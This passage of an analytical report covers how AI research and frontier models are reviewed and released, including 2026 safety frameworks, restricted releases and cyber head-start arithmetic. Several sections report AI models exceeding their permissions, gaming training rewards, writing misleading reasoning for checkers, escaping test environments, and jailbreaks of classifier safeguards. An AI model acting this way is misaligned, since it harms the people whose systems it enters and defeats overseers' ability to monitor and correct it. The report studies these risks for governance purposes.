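The Partnership on AI tried to connect the efforts of researchers, their managers and conferences. After two years of meetings, it published six recommendations in May 2021, in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021):

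1. Researchers should report more about their work in their papers.
2. They should make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project.
4. They should commend researchers who identify harmful consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should have reviewers consider how well a paper deals with its consequences.
6. They should set up a separate process to review papers for risk.

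The extra information in the first recommendation includes how large an advance the paper makes and what the work is for. Researchers who develop a method for altering video, for example, could explain that film studios need it to swap actors' faces, and point readers to programs that detect such changes. They would also report how much computing power they used and what harm the work might cause. The Partnership on AI did not expect researchers to foresee everything, and compared the habit of thinking about consequences to exercising a muscle.

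The recommendation to review research earlier is probably the most useful. A team can still choose a safer question while it has only a plan, but after a year of work it will find reasons to publish. Commitments to funders can make a late change even harder. The Partnership on AI imagined a team that discovers a serious risk halfway through a project, after promising its funder to publish everything.

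Several of its other examples show how a careful team can be put at a disadvantage when others don't change their practices. A conference that requires all data rejects a paper because its authors withheld theirs. A competitor launches a similar system while the careful laboratory is still working on safeguards. A researcher who keeps quiet loses credit for a discovery because there is nowhere to register it privately. American physics journals solved this last problem in 1940 by promising to print the original submission dates, and AI conferences could do the same fairly easily.

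The Partnership on AI also listed ways its advice could go wrong, including resentment and a false sense of security. Discussing harms publicly may even give people ideas for misuse. The Partnership suggested that authors might submit their account of the risks to reviewers only. That would keep the ideas from criminals, but also from other researchers who could point out risks the authors had missed.

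### What researchers think

In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, many researchers supported some form of review before publication. Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people whose papers NeurIPS or ICML had accepted, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of it. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions, including companies and universities, "should practice pre-publication review", which they described as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Twenty per cent strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed.

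Some of the 59% who agreed may support a serious discussion but oppose giving a manager the power to stop a paper, which the question did not cover. People who already knew about AI safety research, or wanted more of it, were more likely to agree.

The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Of those who answered, 84% thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Answers did not differ significantly between universities and companies. Many researchers therefore already accepted that authors might describe their methods but withhold the model, which is roughly what OpenAI was doing.

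Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and they had somewhat weaker publication records. They also answered before ChatGPT was released, when harmful language models were mostly hypothetical. Their answers are useful as history but are a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

AGMAI collected more recent views, though from mathematicians and on a narrower question. More than 600 replied in September 2026 when it asked how AI companies should release mathematical results. AGMAI reported that a clear plurality supported its recommendations, which could still be less than half. The respondents were self-selected, and many probably replied because that month's events had annoyed them. They were also judging how a company should publish results, not whether it should suppress dangerous ones.

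### Papers that nobody sees

All this evidence comes from published research or from people willing to talk. The studies of impact statements covered papers that NeurIPS had accepted. Zhang and colleagues found their respondents through published papers, so they would have missed researchers whose employers did not let them publish. The public knows about DeepMind's blocked papers only because scientists described them to a newspaper.

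A company could fill part of this gap, without describing the papers, by reporting each year how many drafts its reviewers delayed or stopped and whether the reason was concerns about misuse, competition or the law. Readers could then see whether a review that supposedly exists for safety mostly protects products.

Such a count would still leave out papers that nobody wrote. A researcher who expects a refusal may choose another subject before writing a draft, and one who notices a danger early may drop the idea without telling anyone. Neither decision leaves a record, so nobody can say how much AI research people have withheld for fear of misuse, or whether the amount has grown since 2019.

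## How companies decide who may use a new model

The largest AI companies have more detailed written rules for releasing models than for publishing papers. Each company follows its safety framework to test a new model, compare the results with its capability thresholds, choose safeguards and decide who may use the model.

Companies commonly promise to halt development if safeguards are not ready and to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Companies wrote the first of these policies voluntarily, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

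### Testing for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI includes an ability only if it can measure it and can see a plausible way for it to cause severe harm. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

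This definition leaves out most everyday misuse. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because its risks did not fit the definition, so the fake news that worried the company in 2019 would no longer be a reason to withhold a model under these rules. A scammer who clones voices can ruin many families without coming near the threshold. OpenAI relies on its usage rules and on investigating misuse to deal with such people, but it can investigate them only after they have access.

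The version of a model that the public will use refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it could hide what the model can do. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software available. If the company plans to release the weights, its testers may also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which score on each would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model.

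OpenAI treats its test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Anthropic (2026) admits, on the page where it records changes to its framework, that some of its tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques such as giving the model several attempts and counting the best one. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8^10), and an attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

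### Comparing the results with a threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of ability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help.

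OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model it rates High. A model it rates Critical needs them even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, and required OpenAI to halt development of any such model until it had specified them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

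1. The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
2. It can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
3. People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
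4. It can automate the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up.

The list contains no threshold for cyberattacks.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover cyberattacks, several kinds of weapon, and harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped five months earlier. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google prepares a safety case, an argument that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Internal review bodies must accept the safety case before general release.

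All three companies must use judgment, because no test score can determine what counts as "significant" help. OpenAI combines the scores with what it calls holistic judgment. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had done so, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

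Anthropic has also revised its definition of automated research twice since February. The threshold is now met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

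### The baseline and the rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic compare some of a model's abilities with the technology available at a fixed date, so a model doesn't look safer just because the previous year's model was already dangerous. This partly guards against a series of small increases in danger. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

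But the companies do consider rivals' models when they choose safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework, which included this clause, split safety experts. The clause does not let OpenAI drop its safeguards altogether, but the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet if the rival has almost no protection. In that case, the main constraint is the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

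### Choosing safeguards and users

Under OpenAI's framework, the company can argue that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch anyone who gets past the refusals before they do too much harm, or that the people with access will not use the model for severe harm. How the company releases a model depends largely on which of these arguments it can defend.

If a model is below every threshold, the company can release it generally with ordinary safeguards. If the model has crossed one, the company can offer it to everyone but block dangerous topics, as long as the blocks withstand jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards). It can also give the full abilities only to vetted users, or release nothing. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework gives a formula for choosing among these options.

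Anthropic's plans from October 2024 describe how blocking works. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checks each request and the answer as the model writes it. Other programs search past conversations for signs of abuse, starting with an inexpensive model that passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. When someone finds a new jailbreak, staff retrain the classifiers to recognise it.

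A classifier can judge the text of a request but often can't judge its purpose. A security engineer testing her employer's server and a thief planning to rob it may ask for a working exploit in the same words. Vetting users lets a company help the engineer without helping the thief. Anthropic planned to consider whether a partner was trustworthy and whether the partner's project was beneficial, and its current policy still exempts trusted users from some classifiers. But a small, little-known firm may have trouble proving that it is trustworthy.

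### Who can overrule the decision

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation, so the group cannot block a release on its own. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the leaders' decisions.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say. They approve a risk report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each model. The board and the trust must also approve a report only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies'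 models pose similar risks anyway.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two situations. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The second is when the trust requests a review, which it can do at any time. The trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. A model's ability to help someone make a known biological weapon would not by itself require a review. About once a year, Anthropic must also have outsiders check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check does not cover the results of those procedures.

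The companies can also change the rules. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a narrower promise. It will delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. It may pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

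Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one company stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Fermi raised the same objection to holding back alone in 1939. The change also removes the rule that would have cost the company most, and an outsider can't tell from the policy which consideration mattered more.

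Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The board must approve each change after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Employees, journalists and competitors can therefore see rule changes but have no vote on them.

Governments can overrule a company, as the US did with its June order to Anthropic. Independent assessors have much less power. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in November the company invited staff from four research organisations to become "embedded assessors".

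Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even with full access, the assessors could inform the public about a risky release but could not stop it.

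### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In its best-known restriction of 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its record of changes since February doesn't mention adding or removing one. The decision shows that a company can be more cautious than its framework requires. But nobody could have used the framework to predict the restriction or to hold Anthropic to it.

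The company offered the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to The Blaze, the partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and the network equipment maker Cisco. Choosing such partners made sense if the aim was to protect as many people as possible quickly, since a fix from one large supplier reaches every customer who installs it.

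In June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stricter safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected customers. This lets a company sell a model widely without giving everyone its most dangerous abilities. But because the two products differ only in their safeguards, anyone who reliably got past Fable 5's blocks would have something close to Mythos 5.

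A jailbreak that makes the model answer one forbidden question is a minor fault, but one that works on every topic removes the reason for having two versions. In June, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the government's order led the company to suspend both models. Outsiders could not judge whether the jailbreak was narrow or general because the order gave no specific details.

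Anthropic also weakened Fable 5's answers about machine-learning research without disclosing it, and later reversed this. Secretly weakening answers is worse for honest users than refusing, because a student who would look elsewhere after a refusal may spend days following a poor answer. It also makes outside tests less reliable, since an evaluator may conclude that a model lacks an ability that the company has only hidden. Probably the best argument for secrecy is that attackers might be slower to look for a way around a safeguard they don't know about, but a company can still tell users that it limits some topics.

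Anthropic released updated versions of both models at the start of September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company wanted to address complaints about cost, data sharing and a model that refused too readily. Each unnecessary refusal wastes an honest user's time and may lose Anthropic a sale, so a company has a commercial reason to loosen its blocks as well as a safety reason to keep them strict.

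### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra followed its framework more closely. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI thus treated uncertainty about the model's danger as a reason to wait.

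By contrast, Anthropic said that month that a pause on its own most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies were assessing different models under different rules, so their positions don't contradict each other. But they show how much a decision to pause or proceed depends on a company's confidence in safeguards it designed and tested itself.

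After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. It began releasing the model two days later. Under these frameworks, a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards but can still be released. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, selected organisations would get access first and paying customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI initially limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers.

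A better criticism is that OpenAI worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs while Astra was waiting for release. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI knew far more about the danger than it had in 2025, which probably made the safeguards more relevant, but it also had an incentive to choose requirements that Astra could meet.

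Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and kept it from the general public, citing safety concerns.

| Model (2026) | Who got access | Conditions | What led to wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations | Security work, with free usage at first and payment later | Anthropic grew more confident in its safeguards and released Fable 5 in June |
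| Claude Fable 5 (June) | The general public | Stricter safeguards than Mythos 5 | Public from the start, suspended on 12 June and back worldwide by 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Selected customers | Fewer safeguards | Fable 5 served as the public version |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Selected organisations, then paying customers | Refuses advanced cyber requests, with the strongest abilities for trusted testers | More tests and stronger safeguards after the August pause |
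| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | A restricted group | Not open to the general public | None when Google announced it |

Anthropic and OpenAI both widened access to their 2026 models because they had added safeguards, not because they had found the models harmless. The safety of these releases therefore depends on the safeguards continuing to work, so the companies have to maintain them for as long as they offer the models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full, by contrast, after others had published similar models and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

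### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, mainly because of how the model behaved rather than what users might do with it. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' account of a *Wall Street Journal* report in September.

Vetting users does little to prevent harmful actions that a model takes without being asked. Suppose an honest engineer asks a model to repair one server, and the model breaks into another to get a password it needs. Checking the engineer's identity would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's framework lists a separate set of safeguards for a model that acts against instructions, such as limiting its permissions and having people and other programs monitor it. Strong hacking ability can worsen both this problem and deliberate misuse by users, so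 a single model may need both sets of safeguards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and described a new procedure. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed environment with no live internet connection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gets more access, OpenAI relies less on the sandbox and more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring.

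Under the new procedure, using a model inside the company counts as a kind of release and needs approval, so the first decision now comes before the company decides whom to sell the model to. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which does not commit the group to reviewing every one.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether companies should release their strongest future models at all. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

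Two technical worries lay behind the debate. The first was about reinforcement learning, which developers use as part of training and which rewards a model for passing tests. A capable model can learn to get those rewards by cheating or by getting round its guardrails. The second was about the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which developers read to catch such behaviour. Some of the most advanced models had reportedly written misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. If that is common, a company can no longer rely on written reasoning to decide whether a model is ready.

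One argument for internal use is that far fewer people have access to the model. A company knows its employees, can record everything they do with the model and can switch it off without cutting off customers. If the main danger is misuse by strangers, such as swindlers, hostile governments or curious teenagers, internal use removes most of it as long as nobody steals the weights and no rival releases an equivalent.

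IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt its own interests. Several unreleased models had already escaped their test environments or broken into other organisations' systems during 2026. Employees also tend to give an internal model more freedom than the model a customer would get, for example by letting it change the company's own code.

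A company may use a model widely among its own staff without releasing it to customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic described this model as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release, so it is not an example of a model withheld as too dangerous. Staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for programming, longer autonomous tasks and producing data.

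The usual objections to restricted access are also stronger when a company keeps a model for internal use only, because even partners and paying customers cannot check it or benefit from it directly.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which companies would offer their strongest models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A mathematician could submit a problem and receive a proof, for instance, but could not ask the same model to attack a bank. These applications limit what outsiders can request, but the company still has to control the model behind them. OpenAI went further in October, when it published its model's proofs without giving anyone outside the company access to the model.

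NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* reports that some researchers want tight control over access, while others see considerable risk even in internal use. Tight control protects against people who would misuse the model, but the second group worries about the model's own conduct, which would be dangerous with any user. They therefore have more reason to support delaying or stopping training. According to Business Today, Anthropic did this to a small extent when it delayed the start of training for one recent model to strengthen its security.

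The Axios report does not show how many employees hold each view. Axios had more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated a private quarrel between a few people, but worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who are not worried. Some sources also feared that executives would put profits before safety. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that the public should hear from these employees directly.

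Existing rules only partly cover internal models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks than its earlier models, but only for risks from automated research or from the model's own misconduct. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to comply with the law, also applies to some internal models, but only to the risk that they get round human oversight.

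These provisions address what a model might do by itself more than how an employee might use it to cause harm. OpenAI's older framework does require protection against malicious insiders once a model is Critical. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry restrict even chief executives and the most trusted engineers when AI can automate research, but it does not promise to do so if other companies don't.

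## Whether a delay helps defenders more than attackers

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wanted its partners to repair their software before attackers had a similar model. A delay like this protects people only if attackers have to wait and defenders use the time well. Whether both conditions hold depends on the kind of danger, and there are some figures on each from the 2026 releases.

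### Who gains from a piece of knowledge

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether publishing research does more to help people who would misuse it or people who would prevent the misuse. They considered only security, so research that helps misusers more could still be worth publishing for other reasons, such as economic growth.

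They first asked whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publishing it helps attackers little. They warned against thinking only of the most capable attackers, because a state might be able to rebuild a language model from scratch but most scammers could not.

Shevlane and Dafoe did not accept the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish. Every group can make that argument, so they advised researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice on whether to publish. But a developer deciding how long to wait has to consider other groups, because the delay stops working once one of them releases an equivalent.

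Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who is in this zone depends on what the developer releases. Weights help people who could not afford to train the model, code helps weaker programmers, and a new scientific idea helps strong teams that had not thought of it.

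Defenders gain from a publication if it tells them something new and they can find a fix. Sometimes no good fix exists. For example, a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

Finally, the fix has to reach the people at risk. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish such weaknesses because the repairs are much cheaper.

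Shevlane and Dafoe compared publication with secrecy, but the factors they identified also apply to a delay in which the developer shares its work privately with defenders. The delay gives defenders a head start that lasts until attackers can discover and use the same research, and its value depends on what defenders can fix and distribute before then.

### A software flaw, a virus and machine-written text

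The table applies these factors to three kinds of dangerous knowledge.

| | A flaw in a program | A method for making a virus | A model that writes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Only those with expert biologists | Some states would, but most swindlers would not |
| Can they use it? | Easily, once someone has written an exploit | Only with laboratory skills and materials | Easily, once they have the finished model |
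| Can defenders find a fix? | Usually, often within weeks | Sometimes, though HIV still has no vaccine | Partly, with detectors that attackers can learn to evade |
| Can the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, one patient at a time | Slowly, because websites and readers have to change their habits |

People who find a software flaw customarily warn the software's maker first, which gives the maker time to write a patch, a small change to the program that removes the flaw. The finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or, if the patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report on the programme. The delay after the patch gives users time to install it, which matters because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

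This custom works well for software because the finder knows whom to warn, the patch removes the flaw completely, and the maker can send it to everyone over the internet. A biologist who learned how to make a virus more contagious could warn vaccine makers, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine would take them far longer than 90 days, if they could make one at all.

No single manufacturer can be warned about machine-generated text and speech, and the weakness they exploit is often a useful habit. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody wants to give up. Software might detect the fake, but a telephone company would have to monitor private calls to use it, and the software would sometimes flag genuine calls.

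Text detectors are also of limited use, because attackers can test their text against a copy of the detector. The Grover team found that articles that had already evaded its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security when it withheld GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who copied the model, turned the comparison against OpenAI, pointing out that software researchers often wait only about a month. But that is often long enough for the software's maker to finish a patch. No one was close to a similar fix for fake news, so the comparison with software was no reason for OpenAI to wait one month rather than nine.

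Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, largely because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Mythos Preview instead finds and exploits software flaws, which they considered the easiest kind of weakness to repair, so a delay has an unusually good chance of helping defenders. But the number of flaws makes this harder, because the custom of warning the maker developed for people who found flaws one at a time, and Mythos Preview found thousands in software from hundreds of makers.

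### The arithmetic of a head start

If, for illustration, defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, the share still open after *t* months is 0.85^*t*. A four-month head start leaves about 52% of the flaws open, and an eight-month one about 27%. Defenders fix about 48% of the original flaws in the first four months but only 25% in the next four, because fewer remain. In practice they would probably fix even fewer in the later months, since the hardest repairs and the most neglected programs tend to come last.

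Attackers often need only one way in. If a company's network starts with ten exploitable flaws, and each has a 52% chance of still being open, an attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If four more months of delay lower each flaw's chance to 27%, at least one will still be open 96% of the time. For a network that starts with only two flaws, the same four months cut the attacker's chance of finding an open one from 77% to 47%. A longer delay therefore helps organisations that had few flaws to begin with the most.

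Programmers also introduce new flaws as they write new code, which further reduces the benefit of a delay. If a system starts with 1,000 flaws, and each month programmers add 50 and defenders fix 15% of those open, about 681 remain after four months and 515 after eight. The total never falls below about 333, because at that level defenders fix only as many flaws as programmers add. If programmers added 150 a month, the total would stay at 1,000 however long the developer waited.

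A lasting improvement therefore requires defenders to fix flaws faster or programmers to introduce fewer. Anthropic hopes that programmers will eventually use models like Mythos to check new code before releasing it, which would prevent many new flaws. But each stronger model can also find old flaws that its predecessors missed, which adds to the defenders' work.

A patch also protects only the computers that install it. If defenders have patched 48% of the flaws after four months, but only 70% of computers have installed each patch, the average computer still has about 67% of the original flaws.

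### How far open-weight models are behind

A head start ends when an equivalent open-weight model appears. On 29 May, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models* that such models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Epoch AI measures the lag between closed and open-weight models with an index that combines scores from many tests. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Each score is uncertain by several points, so a lag calculated from one pair of models is rough, and the average is more reliable. The index measures general ability, but the length of Anthropic's head start depends on hacking ability.

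The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking ability directly. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considered the evidence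 from the ranges weaker because it had fewer ranges than tasks.

AISI probably slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. It found them cheap to run and hardly restricted by safeguards. A long attempt on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers asked again a few times.

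Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would make the same large jump as Mythos Preview. Another test, announced in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), supports that caution. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit.

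The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%, and could not manage the hardest levels. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. In July, open models were close behind on many hacking tasks, but people who wanted to use them for the hardest exploits still had to wait.

### Rivals and leaks

Another closed model caught up with Mythos Preview on one test much sooner. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, from start to finish. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it became the second model to do so, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

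Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation, but Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was still the strongest on two tests of writing exploits. GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so OpenAI could still control its use. From late April, though, the protection from restricting Mythos Preview depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Meanwhile the best models kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken into a much better defended range in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this range contained no route that its designers had planted. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what a user could do after getting past them. Defenders who prepared for Mythos Preview in April had to prepare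 for stronger attacks by December.

A leak can end a head start before any rival catches up. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. In 2026 there were also reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic could cut off such users, but Meta could not retrieve the leaked files.

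Inviting more defenders also creates more opportunities for a leak. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one partner does so within four months is about 18% with 50 partners and about 55% with 200. The extra partners may still be worthwhile if they repair important software, but a developer cannot assume that the defenders' head start will last until its rivals catch up.

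### What Glasswing's partners found

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, had about 50 partners in May. Anthropic reported on 22 May that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws it classed as high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

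Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed. It also withheld most of the details, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's word. There were some visible signs of repairs, such as Palo Alto Networks' latest release, which contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It published more figures on this work, and the table compares them over five months. The May figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's online dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from Anthropic (2026).

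| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
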